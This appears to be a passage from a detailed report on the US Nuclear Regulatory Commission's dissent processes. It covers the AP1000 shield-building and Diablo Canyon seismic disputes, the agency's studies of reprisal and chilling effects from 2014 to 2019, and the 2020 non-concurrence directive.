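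In October 2009 NRC staff sent Westinghouse their concerns about the building, and the company redesigned it. The new design used two versions of the sandwich. In the closely tied version, which makes up about 40 percent of the wall, the bars are about six inches apart. It is used where loads are highest, which is near the base, the air inlets and the joints with other structures. In the other 60 percent, the bars are about 18 inches apart. (The NRC blacked out the exact spacings at Westinghouse's request, so the spacings given here are estimates from the wall's thickness.) The reviewers agreed that the closely tied version was acceptable, but Ma objected to the widely tied one.

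### The failed test and Ma's objection

Westinghouse had planned to prove both versions by testing them, including for ductility. A ductile wall bends and stretches a long way before it breaks, instead of snapping as a brittle wall does. Ductility is usually measured by dividing how far the wall has moved when it fails by how far it had moved when the steel began to yield. Ma put the required ratio at three, so a wall that started to yield after moving one inch would have to reach three inches before failing.

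The closely tied version passed, but the widely tied version broke suddenly during an out-of-plane shear test, before Westinghouse could finish it. In another test, with the load running along the wall, the laboratory reached its limit before it could establish the wall's ductility, so Westinghouse relied on comparable Japanese results instead. On 3 September 2010 the company argued that the widely tied areas carried so little load that they did not need to be ductile. Ma's branch accepted this argument in the safety evaluation it issued on 27 September. Ma, the lead reviewer, dated his dissent the same day.

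Ma first argued that the building's behaviour was poorly understood. The structure is irregular and joined on one side to a neighbouring building along a stepped boundary, so an earthquake would twist it. Nobody had tested the sandwich wall under twisting, or under simultaneous loads perpendicular and parallel to its face. Ma therefore considered the calculated loads only approximations. A brittle wall, unlike a ductile one, could not survive an error in them by yielding and passing some of the load to adjacent parts of the structure. He wrote that if a missile or an aircraft struck the brittle part, "the impact energy could shatter the wall as it does to a glass cup".

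Ma also relied on the American Concrete Institute's code for nuclear structures, which the NRC endorses. He read it as prohibiting designs that fail in a brittle way, and calculated that a wall following its rule for impacts would need tie bars about eight inches apart. Other shield buildings had to meet the code, so he thought the NRC was setting a lower standard for a building with more safety functions. He offered to concur if Westinghouse made the whole wall ductile. Two NRC consultants had proposed doing this by using the closely tied version everywhere or finding another that passed the test.

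### The staff's answer

The staff who supported the evaluation accepted that the tests had not shown the widely tied wall to be ductile, but argued that it would never carry enough load to break. Westinghouse calculated that the whole building would stay elastic in the largest earthquake the design had to withstand, springing back without permanent damage. It then ran a "pushover" analysis, which simulates pushing on the building harder and harder until parts of it yield. At about three times the design earthquake, the high stresses were still in the closely tied areas. Those areas would yield first and limit the load on the brittle ones.

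The staff also read the concrete code differently. Many designers assume that a building will absorb some of an earthquake's energy by yielding, so they design it for smaller forces. The code then requires ductility so that the building can yield safely. Westinghouse had not reduced its design forces, so the staff saw no basis in the code for requiring ductility throughout the wall. In any case, the code was not binding, because the NRC had endorsed it only as guidance.

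The staff found a weakness in one of Ma's comparisons. He had compared the brittle sandwich specimen with one of ordinary reinforced concrete that had nearly the same amount of tie steel, and the ordinary concrete looked far tougher. But the ordinary concrete specimen had been under a compressive load that strengthened it, and it contained more shear reinforcement. After allowing for both differences, the staff calculated that the two specimens would be about equally strong. This weakens Ma's claim about strength more than his claim about ductility, since the sandwich specimen had still failed suddenly.

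Both sides cited eminent consultants. Frank Vecchio, one of the experts on whom Ma relied, wrote in July 2010 that the code's earthquake chapter dealt mainly with frames and did not directly cover a shell like the shield building. He still thought its principle should apply, so that the wall would yield before it snapped under a load much larger than anyone expected. The staff replied that two other leading consultants also found no justification in the code for requiring this. The two opinions are compatible, since a ductile wall would have given better protection against an unforeseen load, but the NRC may still have lacked a clear rule requiring one.

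Thomas Bergman, the director of the engineering division and the document's sponsor, reached much the same conclusion in Section C of Form 757. He agreed that Ma's changes would make the structure more robust, but found they were not needed to meet the regulations. He credited Ma and other staff with improvements that Westinghouse had already made, including added tie bars, thicker steel plates and a redesigned roof. Ordinary review by Ma and his colleagues apparently changed the building much more than his non-concurrence did.

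In response to Ma's objection, staff clarified the safety evaluation's account of the pushover analysis and the grounds for their conclusion, but Westinghouse did not have to alter the design. Bergman did not ask Ma to concur in the revised text because the revisions did not address Ma's concerns. The people answering an objection could also be close to the document in dispute. Brian Thomas, Ma's branch chief, commented on the objection as his supervisor and was one of three people who wrote the staff's detailed response. Another came from the NRC's research office, which gave the response some outside input.

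Ma wrote a rebuttal and attached a review from May 2010 in which Brookhaven National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, had "no confidence" in the quality assurance of one set of Westinghouse's computer analyses. This was a serious criticism, particularly as Bergman had said that he lacked specific reasons to reject the company's modelling. But after Brookhaven's review, Westinghouse supplemented its report in June and September, and the staff considered the later material adequate. Ma also quoted questions from Britain's nuclear regulator about ductility and combined loads. They show that another regulator wanted more evidence on the same points, but they support his case less strongly than findings would have.

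### Certification and a second objection

On 4 September 2010, before filing, Ma had emailed colleagues that the reviewers studying tornado and aircraft impacts might have assumed the wall was ductile, which he called a "loose end". The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards examined a similar problem in a letter of 19 January 2011, which the NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2012-002* quotes at length. The committee agreed that an aircraft could put high loads on the widely tied areas and that these areas could fail in a brittle way. It therefore wanted evidence that Westinghouse's computer model could reproduce such a failure. Westinghouse compared the model with a test on a widely tied beam, and the results agreed well. The committee concluded that the aircraft assessment met the NRC's rule, once Westinghouse had made changes to resolve problems that NRC inspectors had found.

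In 2011, World Nuclear News' *AP1000 concerns for NRC* reported that the NRC had told Westinghouse to resolve further issues with the shield building and the peak pressure inside the containment. Westinghouse replied that none was significant for safety. The campaign group Friends of the Earth responded to a statement by the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, with *AP1000 nuclear reactor design in grave danger* (2011), which called the flaws serious. Opponents also cited the shield building in NC WARN's *PETITION to Suspend AP1000 Rulemaking*. The new issues are weak evidence for Ma's position, because the NRC was asking Westinghouse to document that its design was adequate, not to make the whole wall ductile. The NRC certified the amended design in December 2011.

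Certification made the design an established position, and Ma challenged it with a DPO dated 29 June 2012. He now argued that the building was unsafe because its wall was too thin as well as too brittle. The panel, which reported in February 2014, agreed with Ma that the concrete code requires ductility in every structural component, which the staff had denied in 2010. But it concluded that the shield building met the code's detailed rules for walls of its type and would behave in a ductile way in an earthquake.

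The panel compared three analyses of an aircraft hitting the wall, from Westinghouse, the NRC's researchers and the panel's own consultant. The aircraft did not break through in any of them. Ma pointed out that analyses of other buildings had called for concrete about six feet thick. The panel answered that the AP1000's wall is curved, and that a curved wall carries much of a sideways load by compression, as an arch does. Flat walls, including the flat pieces that Westinghouse had tested, lack this advantage. The agreement between three separate analyses is reassuring, although they shared some general modelling methods.

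The office director ruled against Ma on 27 February 2015, almost 32 months after the date on his DPO and about eight times the 120 calendar days the 2004 directive allowed for a complex case. But the director also ordered an inspection of Westinghouse's work on whether an aircraft could send debris from the roof tank onto the containment vessel. The inspectors finished in 2016 and agreed with Westinghouse that the vessel would hold.

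Ma appealed in March 2015. The EDO, Mark Satorius, asked a working group to judge whether the earlier answers were reasonable, without repeating the technical review. The group concluded that they were, but it could not find details of how Westinghouse had distributed the earthquake forces in the pushover analysis, or any check that the results were realistic. It recommended verifying both and checking that the wall was strong enough in shear where the "fuse" was supposed to form. It made these recommendations in 2016 or later, more than five years after the staff had used the pushover analysis to answer Ma. The design did not depend on that analysis alone, but these were still sensible checks to make before certification.

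The group also could find no document showing that the NRC and Westinghouse had agreed on a ductility target, as Ma maintained they had. The final safety evaluation described the target as Westinghouse's own proposal. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act*, Ma later raised similar concerns about another company's reactor building, and managers dismissed them in April 2021.

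### Three earthquakes in one licence

Peck's dispute was mainly about the terms of an existing licence. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) operates the two reactors at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast. In his non-concurrence, Peck described the three earthquake analyses in the plant's licensing documents. A copy of the non-concurrence is enclosed with Macfarlane (2014), a letter from Allison Macfarlane, then the NRC's chairman, to Representative Lois Capps. The accelerations below are fractions of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

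| Analysis | Peak ground acceleration | What PG&E had to show | Method of calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design Earthquake | 0.2 g | Equipment needed for continued operation would still work | Very conservative |
| Double Design Earthquake | 0.4 g | The reactor's cooling system would stay intact, accident equipment would work and the plant could shut down | Very conservative |
| Hosgri earthquake | 0.75 g | The plant could shut down safely after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the Hosgri fault | More realistic |

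A smaller earthquake can be a harder test for a plant to pass than a larger one, depending on how much damping engineers assume. Damping is the loss of an earthquake's energy as buildings and equipment shake, and assuming less of it results in stronger calculated shaking at the equipment. The Double Design Earthquake began with much less ground movement than the Hosgri earthquake, but it produced higher calculated shaking at some places in the plant, including the steam generators.

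In November 2008 PG&E told the NRC about a newly discovered feature, later called the Shoreline fault, about a mile from the plant. By January 2011 the company had concluded that this fault and two others nearby could each produce about 70 percent more ground motion than the Double Design Earthquake, or about 0.68 g compared with 0.4 g. This was still below the Hosgri figure of 0.75 g.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of analysis was important. Suppose the conservative method multiplies the ground motion by five to estimate the shaking at a pump, while the realistic method multiplies it by two. The older analyses would have shown that the pump could survive 2.0 g for the Double Design Earthquake and 1.5 g for Hosgri. Under the realistic method, the new faults would shake the pump at 1.36 g and it would pass, but under the conservative method they would shake it at 3.4 g, well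 above the 2.0 g it had been shown to survive.

PG&E at first declined to make an operability determination, the NRC's term for a formal assessment of whether equipment can still do its job. It completed one in June 2011, relying on the Hosgri analysis. In August the NRC concluded that PG&E had to evaluate the new information against all three earthquakes. In October PG&E asked the agency to amend the licence so that Hosgri would be the main standard for a safe shutdown.

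### One word in an inspection report

The NRC then prepared an inspection report stating that "the inspectors" had found an initial basis for reasonable assurance that the equipment would withstand the new ground motion. Peck, one of the inspectors, disagreed. He filed a non-concurrence in January 2012, arguing that PG&E had followed neither the NRC's guidance nor its own procedure.

NRC guidance allowed a plant to use an alternative method of calculation in an operability determination, but Peck argued that PG&E had replaced one required earthquake with another. The Hosgri analysis also used less strict limits for some parts. For the Double Design Earthquake, PG&E had to show that the pipes and vessels holding the reactor's cooling water would meet the limits of an engineering code written into NRC regulations. It also had to show that certain fans would still cool the containment building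 after an accident. Peck said PG&E had shown neither at the higher ground motion. He wanted the NRC to cite the company for a violation.

Peck noted that equipment can be "inoperable" under the rules without being unsafe, and he did not claim that the plant was about to fail. But the procedural question had large practical consequences, because if PG&E had to declare important equipment inoperable, it could keep running the reactors only for a limited time without further NRC involvement.

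His supervisor wrote that nobody disputed the facts and that the questions were procedural. On 30 January staff from the regional office, the reactor licensing office and the research office met to settle the agency's position. They agreed that ground motion and damping assumptions have to match. The new estimates fitted the assumptions in the Hosgri analysis, so using them in the older calculations would produce a number with no technical justification. On this reasoning, the 3.4 g in the example above was a product of the method, not a prediction of how hard the pump would shake. The staff considered PG&E's comparison with Hosgri adequate for the moment, and expected the licence amendment to settle how the company should complete its assessment.

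This answer is persuasive about immediate safety, at least for equipment that the Hosgri analysis covered, but less satisfying about the licence. The NRC had said in August that the new information had to be compared with all three earthquakes, and almost six months later it decided not to ask PG&E to use the new ground motion in the analyses for two of them. Neil O'Keefe, the branch chief who signed the inspection report, tried to reconcile the positions by explaining that the August conclusion had not directly addressed operability. He also acknowledged that the licensing documents provided no clear basis for judging the new faults. Peck thought that PG&E had to meet the existing standard until the NRC changed it, while his managers thought that the standard first needed clarification.

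In response to the non-concurrence, the NRC changed "the inspectors concluded" to "the staff concluded" in the disputed sentence, but left the conclusion the same. The report therefore no longer attributed to Peck a view he rejected. The NRC cited PG&E for failing to perform an operability evaluation between June and October 2011, but rejected the violation Peck had proposed, and he maintained his objection.

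The filing had a greater effect on the agency's explanation. O'Keefe later added 33 comments to the margins of Peck's text, answering it almost claim by claim. Some corrected what he considered errors, such as applying a federal siting rule newer than PG&E's licence applications. Others labelled a statement as the inspector's opinion. The comments show the disagreement in much more detail than the short answer on the form, although O'Keefe wrote them alone and Peck's replies are not beside them.

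### Peck's DPO and the public dispute

The NRC's researchers examined the Shoreline fault separately in *Confirmatory Analysis of Seismic Hazard at the Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2012). The agency concluded that year that the fault would cause no stronger shaking than the plant had already been evaluated for. This supported the managers' view of the physical danger, but Peck still thought they were comparing the fault with the wrong part of the licence.

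Peck filed a DPO on 19 July 2013, according to New Times, a local newspaper. In the DPO, published as NRC's *Diablo Canyon Seismic DPO*, he argued that the staff's actions conflicted with the regulations and with the plant's operating licence. He argued that the NRC should require a licence amendment before accepting the new earthquake information, and that the reactors should be closed in the meantime. In *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, Peck described the risk more cautiously. He wrote that he had noted no immediate or significant safety problem, but that operating outside a plant's approved design had contributed to nuclear accidents in the past.

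By then Peck was an instructor at the NRC's training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Friends of the Earth's *Document raises safety questions for Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant* pointed out that he had moved nine months after his non-concurrence. New Times' *Calculational garbage* reported that he had been the plant's senior inspector since 2007. The timing alone does not establish a reprisal, because a move after five years could also have been routine.

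While the DPO was pending, Capps, whose district included the plant, asked for Peck's non-concurrence at a hearing of two House subcommittees on 12 December 2013. NRC staff sent her office an electronic copy before the hearing ended, and Macfarlane sent paper copies of the form and O'Keefe's comments in January. Peck had asked the NRC to make the DPO public, and Capps and Senator Barbara Boxer had requested it, but the NRC had not released it when Friends of the Earth posted a copy in August 2014. The Associated Press reported on the document that month in a story that the Christian Science Monitor ran as *California earthquakes may pose threat to nuclear plant, expert says*.

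The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* described internal NRC emails and memos that the group had obtained in January 2014 through a freedom of information request. They indicated that NRC reviewers had found PG&E's licence amendment request unacceptable and planned to reject it. The group thought there was little doubt that Peck was right. The emails do not settle whether he was, because reviewers could have rejected the request for other reasons, but they expose a weakness in the answer to Peck's non-concurrence, which had relied on the amendment to resolve the question.

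The DPO panel ruled against Peck, and so did the agency on appeal in September 2014. The NRC maintained that there was more than one appropriate way to evaluate the new earthquake information and that the plant could withstand any shaking from the Shoreline fault. PG&E published a report the same day reaching the same conclusion about the fault, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. Peck told the newspaper that he had "apparently" misapplied the plant's licence. He wrote in *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (15 September 2014) that the agency had carefully considered his recommendations.

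## What the agency's own studies found about reprisal and delay, 2014 to 2019

In February 2014, with Ma's and Peck's DPOs both still open, the Office of Enforcement sent the EDO an assessment of the non-concurrence process. By the end of 2018, the agency had also completed a study of reprisal, a second assessment and an improvement project. Staff working on these found plenty of evidence that employees feared the consequences of objecting and that cases took too long, but much less evidence about whether supervisors had punished anyone.

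### The 2014 assessment

The assessment drew on eight sources, which Dingbaum listed in a memorandum that April. They included the 2010 audit, case records, the inspector general's survey of all staff, a study of other organisations and a separate survey of people who had used the process. The Office of Enforcement concluded that the process was generally sound and that the vast majority of employees knew about it and would be willing to use it. But it saw problems in how people behaved during cases, and it planned to address concerns about negative consequences for filers.

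The responses to the survey of filers were much more negative. The office had sent it to people whose cases closed between 2007 and the end of 2013. Of those who took part, 75 percent reported a poor performance review after objecting, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). In addition, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, 25 percent thought managers had passed them over for promotion, and 25 percent reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues. Only 32 percent said managers had fully considered their views before deciding.

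The percentages suggest that very few people answered the question about consequences. Six, five, two and two people out of eight would produce 75, 63, 25 and 25 percent. Totals of 16 or 24 would also fit, but none of these totals could produce the 32 percent from the question about consideration, so fewer people probably answered the question about consequences. That question offered a list of possible consequences, and the agency did not add a yes-or-no question until its next survey. Filers who had suffered no harm may have skipped the list. If so, the 75 percent is a share of the people who reported some kind of harm, and the share of all filers would be lower.

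These were also perceptions. The Office of Enforcement wrote that the inspector general had substantiated several claims that employees received poor reviews after objecting, but the 2010 auditors had confirmed only that three ratings fell and had not established why.

The agency published the assessment in June 2014, after Senator Edward Markey cited it at a hearing. Markey said that a growing number of NRC whistleblowers had told his staff of systematic retaliation. An agency spokesman replied that the head of the risk analysis division had filed an objection that year and still had his job. One senior manager's experience is little evidence of how the agency treats engineers several levels below him. *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a post on the blog Nuke Power Talk, defended the process as one of the agency's strengths. In its own post, the NRC called the negative feedback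 the most useful part in many respects, and promised better training and clearer expectations for supervisors who receive a differing view.

### Pedersen's study of reprisal

Two staff surveys in 2015 led the agency to adopt a plan for building trust, which included a task to address fear of retaliation. Renée Pedersen, who had managed the non-concurrence process and the DPO programme for many years, took on this task with help from several offices and the staff union. She sent the resulting report, *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect* (2018), to the director of the Office of Enforcement on 12 January, shortly before retiring.

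In a blog post about its DPO programme, the NRC (2014) described itself as unique in assessing such programmes and publishing the results. But when Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists requested Pedersen's study under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency at first withheld all of it. In June it released a redacted copy in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

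Pedersen defined reprisal broadly, to include both retaliation, meaning an adverse personnel action by the employer, and harassment by co-workers that might not break any law. A chilling effect required only a perception that managers discourage concerns or that someone will suffer for raising them. For example, an employee who loses a place on a training course for budget reasons might wrongly blame an earlier objection and tell colleagues, who then keep quiet about their own concerns even though no reprisal has occurred.

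Most of her figures came from the inspector general's periodic survey of all staff.

| Statement in the survey | Earlier agreement | Agreement in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up most of the time | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| Truth can go up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| Local management actively seeks to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

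The long-term gains were large, but responses to the first two statements had not changed significantly since 2009. The survey's response rate fell from 87 percent in 2009 to 70 percent in 2015, and the 30 percent who did not respond could have been more fearful or just less interested.

Staff worried more about using the formal processes than about speaking up in general. About a third thought that using the non-concurrence process or the DPO programme would harm a career, and about half didn't know, understandably, since so few have tried either. Around 62 percent would be willing to use them. About 15 percent would not, and 82 percent of that group, or about one in eight of all those surveyed, gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. Many in this substantial minority may never have had a serious objection to file.

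A separate federal survey in 2017 was a little more encouraging. Of the 2,403 NRC employees who answered, 69 percent believed they could raise concerns or different opinions without negative consequences, up from 65 percent the year before. Another 17 percent disagreed. Among people who left the agency between January 2014 and March 2017 and answered an exit survey, 7 percent named fear of reprisal as a factor in leaving.

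Pedersen also had a second survey of filers, covering cases that closed from 2014 to 2016. The NRC blacked out the response rates and nearly all the results of both filer surveys, saying the groups were so small that the figures could identify people. The released text shows that fewer non-concurrence filers reported harm to their performance evaluations in the second survey than in the first, and that response rates fell.

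Someone leaked the page on DPO filers to Lochbaum, who published it. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, inferred from percentages such as 11 and 22 that nine people had probably answered in 2013. In 2016 every result was 0 or 100 percent. All the respondents felt they had been left out of work activities and passed over for advancement, as Utility Dive reported, but Lochbaum acknowledged that "all" could mean one person. He had heard privately from more than one filer who reported harm in the survey. Even so, 100 percent of a handful of volunteers is not enough to estimate how often DPO filers suffer reprisal. Pedersen warned both against generalising from the filer surveys and against using their small size to dismiss what people said.

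### Five reports and no known outcomes

Pedersen asked the inspector general, the personnel office, the lawyers, the civil rights office and the union how many people had formally reported reprisal. She found what appeared to be five reports in three years. She could not learn their outcomes, and she could not be sure they were separate cases because one complaint could pass through several offices. The NRC had no central record of such complaints. The study therefore contains no count of substantiated reprisals, but this is not evidence that there were none.

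For comparison, the agency received about 30 complaints a year under its policy on harassment based on race, sex, age and similar grounds, and looked into all of them. That policy did not cover harassment for expressing a differing view, though many employees apparently thought it did. The directives on non-concurrences and DPOs banned reprisal but gave no one the authority to investigate it. An employee could complain to the inspector general, who might refer the matter to the managers the employee was complaining about. Pedersen thought this could make people reluctant to report, but acknowledged that she had only anecdotes and other organisations' experience as evidence.

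Employees' legal protection was also unclear. The agency had told staff that the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects whistleblowers in the nuclear industry, covered them too. In 2017 it removed this from its training because the protection was unsettled. According to Labor Department guidance, the government's immunity from lawsuits probably barred complaints against the NRC under the Act. Employees could still use other whistleblower laws and the grievance procedure.

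Pedersen concluded that the data did not establish that reprisal was pervasive, but that fear of it might be keeping people quiet. Her nine ideas included a survey question asking staff directly whether they had experienced reprisal, a policy with procedures for investigating it, and a panel to advise supervisors before they acted against someone who had objected. In one of her examples, a supervisor wants to lower an employee's rating for communication because a non-concurrence was badly written. The panel would ask whether the employee's other writing was also poor. If it was, the supervisor could base the lower rating on that other writing. If not, the panel would advise against the lower rating. Several members of Pedersen's group thought the panel, the policy and extra training were unnecessary or inappropriate.

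### The 2018 assessment and the improvement project

The agency's 2018 assessment covered both formal processes. It combined the relevant results from the two all-staff surveys with a new survey of people directly involved in non-concurrences and DPOs, who added extensive written comments. The assessment became the main written source for an improvement project that the Office of Enforcement had started in March. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reported the results in November.

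John Harrison, a specialist in improving work processes, added interviews and written comments to the material from the assessment. He interviewed the current and former EDOs, all the regional administrators, and the director of every office that had handled a case. He also spoke to employees who answered an invitation from the EDO or were recommended by colleagues. Outside the agency, he consulted the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Department of Energy, two power companies and the industry's trade association. In all, he collected more than 400 concerns and 200 suggestions.

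Harrison labelled each concern as about effectiveness, efficiency, both or neither, and recorded the role that the person raising it had played in past cases. Filers were mainly concerned about effectiveness, which includes whether reviewers are independent and whether an objection can change the outcome. The managers who decided cases were mainly concerned about efficiency, such as how many hours a case takes. The split was the same for non-concurrences and DPOs. Harrison called this split the project's biggest challenge, because the agency had to make the processes work better while spending fewer staff hours on them.

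The split is unsurprising, since an engineer who files once in a career wants her argument examined properly, while a division director has to find people to examine it and explain the delay to an applicant. The counts don't show how many people held each view, because Harrison counted concerns and one person could raise a dozen. His interviews also covered senior managers more systematically than ordinary staff.

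Data from the agency's tracking systems confirmed the complaints that cases were slow, but Harrison could not use it to check the other complaints. Deciders may well have been right that objections took too much effort, but the agency did not regularly measure that effort, so Harrison recommended that it start recording the hours spent on each case.

Harrison's account of effectiveness covers both the fear of reprisal, which can keep people from filing, and the quality of review. He described a "viable" differing view as one that, under the right conditions, would substantially change a decision or the basis for it. The agency benefits from such a view only if the person files and the process then reaches an appropriate decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten engineers have viable objections, five file, and reviewers recognise four of the five. The agency then benefits from four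 of the ten objections. Perfect reviewing would raise that to five, while persuading all ten to file would raise it to eight with no improvement in reviewing. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a process that treats filers badly can lose more good objections by discouraging people from filing than by rejecting the objections it receives.

### What Harrison recommended

Harrison made 20 recommendations and expected seven to have the biggest effect. Of these seven, he thought better conflict-handling skills would help with the most concerns. He suggested an ombudsman, a neutral person who would coach the participants, look for informal solutions and talk to the filer afterward about how the case had gone.

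Other organisations' practice supported the idea. In 2013 a consulting firm, LinkVisum, examined how NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic organisation, the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre and the company Pfizer handled dissent. All except the aviation body had an ombudsman, as did the Department of Energy. But the three government bodies in LinkVisum's study measured performance only through staff surveys, so the comparison is better evidence that ombudsmen were common than that they worked. The drug centre reported better survey results after it made differing opinions more visible, and Harrison cited this example in support of posting the agency's follow-up actions on an internal web page.

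He also wanted the Office of Enforcement to step in as soon as it heard that someone was about to file, and try to settle the matter by discussion or mediation. For the engineer in the generator case, a meeting might restore the licence condition in a day. But an employee who already fears reprisal could take a call from headquarters as pressure to drop the objection.

The remaining major theme was matching effort to an issue's importance. Filers would rate the importance of their issue, as the 2023 DPO rules later required. For DPOs, a small team of respected experts would help evaluate the issue, and the deciding official could then use a panel of fewer than three people or no panel. Harrison's example of a case that might not need a panel was a repeat of an old issue with no new information, where the official was confident in the earlier review. That seems sensible, though the filer may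 be disputing whether that confidence is justified. Filers would keep the right to appeal in these cases. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, was still asking that differing views not consume "disproportionate resources".

Under the 2014 directive, a document signer with a "compelling reason" could sign before anyone had finished evaluating a non-concurrence. Harrison recommended requiring the signer to coordinate first with the director of the Office of Enforcement. This would make it harder to bypass an objection unnoticed, though it would not give the director a veto.

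Harrison did not propose changing the rules on when employees could file. The aviation body allowed non-concurrences only on management directives, and only for serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process. The NRC's senior managers largely agreed that their agency should not adopt such limits, and that any savings should come after an employee had filed. They would keep both processes even if no objection changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal way to express a view and get an answer. According to Harrison's evidence, however, filers also wanted the process to affect decisions.

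A strict entry test for objections would also create a practical difficulty. Someone has to look at an objection before deciding that it is unimportant, so the test would move part of the review to an earlier stage and give the filer less chance to explain.

### How many objections staff filed

Staff filed few objections throughout this period. The NRC's presentation on differing views charts non-concurrences for each year from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that ends at 25, so even the busiest year had no more than about 25. The 2010 auditors' incomplete search had found about seven a year for the early period. DPOs were rarer. The presentation charts them on a scale that ends at 10, and the NRC counted 28 between 2004 and late 2014, or just under three a year.

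Harrison argued against judging the process by a rise or fall in these numbers, because either could happen for good or bad reasons. If non-concurrences fell from 16 to eight in a year, branch chiefs might have become better at settling disagreements, employees might have been deterred by seeing a filer lose a promotion, or the agency might have issued fewer contentious documents. A rise to 24 could mean that staff trusted the process more, or that managers had stopped listening to objections unless someone filed a form.

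Knowing how many objections staff settle informally would help distinguish these explanations, but Harrison thought this number could not be measured because such disagreements are part of ordinary work on thousands of decisions a year. He suggested instead judging, at the end of each case, how well participants had lived up to the agency's values. That could reveal mistreatment but would be a poor measure of whether the agency reached the right technical answer. His recommendation to track which cases "made a positive difference" was closer to the purpose of the process, though managers and filers might disagree about which cases those were.

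### Was the agency's own workplace chilled?

Lochbaum had no doubt that the NRC had a chilled work environment. Pedersen defined this as one where the chilling effect is not isolated, for example because it affects several people, and Lochbaum concluded from the survey results that the NRC met its own definition. He was right under the literal wording. In the 2017 federal survey alone, 17 percent of 2,403 respondents, about 400 people, said they could not raise concerns without negative consequences. But almost any large organisation would meet such a low standard, so meeting it doesn't tell us how serious the problem was.

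His comparison with nuclear plants is more telling. Historically, the NRC thought a plant might need its management's attention when at least 20 percent of employees feared retaliation for raising concerns. Pedersen estimated from the surveys that about 20 percent of NRC employees believed speaking up could lead to reprisal. The threshold wasn't absolute, and reaching it did not prove that managers had retaliated against anyone. Still, the agency would find it hard to justify holding itself to a lower standard than the companies it regulates. Lochbaum added that, in all but one of his years at the Union of Concerned Scientists, more NRC workers had contacted him than workers from all the nuclear plants combined. People who contact a campaign group aren't a representative sample, but the pattern is consistent with some staff lacking confidence in the internal routes.

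The agency described its response in its 2019 *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, which a new law required. It emphasised that Pedersen's study was not a consensus product or a final agency analysis, and pointed to existing protections such as grievance procedures and the inspector general. A group of managers had compared the recent staff surveys and found neutral to slightly positive trends in willingness to use the Differing Views Program. The EDO had accepted seven of Pedersen's nine ideas, leaving out the panel to check proposed personnel actions and an annual award for supporting people who speak up.

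Several of the seven accepted ideas led to the same actions. A month-long awareness campaign, planned for April 2019, counted towards three of them. So did a proposed "neutral fact-finding process" for allegations of retaliation, on which the EDO was due to decide by the end of June. This process was also the agency's only response to Pedersen's call for a comprehensive policy against reprisal. As the agency described it, the process would cover retaliation for taking part in the Differing Views Program, but Pedersen had also wanted to protect people who raised concerns outside the formal processes. It could still have filled an important gap, because nobody running the formal processes had the authority to investigate.

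The agency listed the formal assessment of the programme as complete in December 2018, and the EDO was to assign work on its recommendations by the end of April. The agency also listed the decision to create an advisory subgroup on differing views as complete, though the subgroup did not yet exist.

Pedersen's most basic proposal had been to ask all employees whether they had experienced reprisal. The agency marked its work on the survey questions as complete too, because it had suggested some to the inspector general in 2018. But the next survey had been delayed from fiscal year 2019 to 2020, and the questions were still under discussion.

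## The 2020 directive: how a non-concurrence is filed, reviewed and decided

In March 2014 the NRC replaced the interim policy with a final directive. The document sponsor no longer answered objections. Instead, an approver, who had to be a senior executive, oversaw each review and picked a coordinator to gather views and write the evaluation. The approver was normally the person signing the document, if that person was a senior executive, so a division director could judge an objection to a letter she was about to sign.

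The NRC revised the directive in November 2020. The approver is now normally the senior executive above the document signer. A signer who needs to issue a document before the review ends must first coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement. The revision also introduced rapid resolution, an attempt to settle the disagreement informally. The NRC added rapid resolution to the DPO programme in 2023.

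The change of approver makes little difference to routine work. A branch chief, who is generally not a senior executive, normally signs ordinary licence amendments, so under the 2014 directive objections already went to the first senior executive above the chief. In the generator case, that would be the division director under either version. The new rule makes a difference when a division director or someone more senior signs, for example to refuse an application.

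The steps below follow the 2020 text, which predates the deadlines of March 2026.

### Who can object, and to what

The engineer in the generator case qualifies because she wrote part of the safety evaluation. A colleague who used to work on diesel generators and agrees with her, but has no role in the package, has no right to file. If he has specific information that would improve the decision, he can ask his supervisor, the signer, another manager or the programme manager for permission, but they can refuse. The 2014 directive was slightly less restrictive. It advised signers to let such an employee file, and it also gave the right to file to people who would normally work on the document because they were standing in for someone.

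If an employee has objected in conversation, the signer can also invite them to file a non-concurrence. This may be quicker than dealing with a differing professional opinion (DPO) after the document comes out.

People who can't file a DPO can't file a non-concurrence either. The directive also excludes contractors and members of certain advisory committees. An agency lawyer who isn't arguing a case can still object to a safety evaluation on a related subject.

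The process covers most documents in concurrence, including administrative ones, but not documents about personnel matters, such as promotions, appraisals, discipline, security clearances and reorganisations. The engineer therefore couldn't use it to oppose a plan to merge two technical branches, even if she thought the merger would leave nobody qualified to check diesel generators. Subjects of collective bargaining are also excluded. Allegations of fraud, misconduct, retaliation or mismanagement should go to the inspector general.

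### Notice, form and screening

Suppose the generator package reaches the electrical branch on Tuesday 10 June, and the engineer sees that her licence condition has been changed to a commitment. Before filing a non-concurrence, she has to try informal discussion, unless there are "extenuating circumstances", which the directive does not define. She talks to her chief and the project manager that morning, but they don't resolve the disagreement. That afternoon she tells her chief and the licensing branch chief, who will sign the amendment, that she intends to file.

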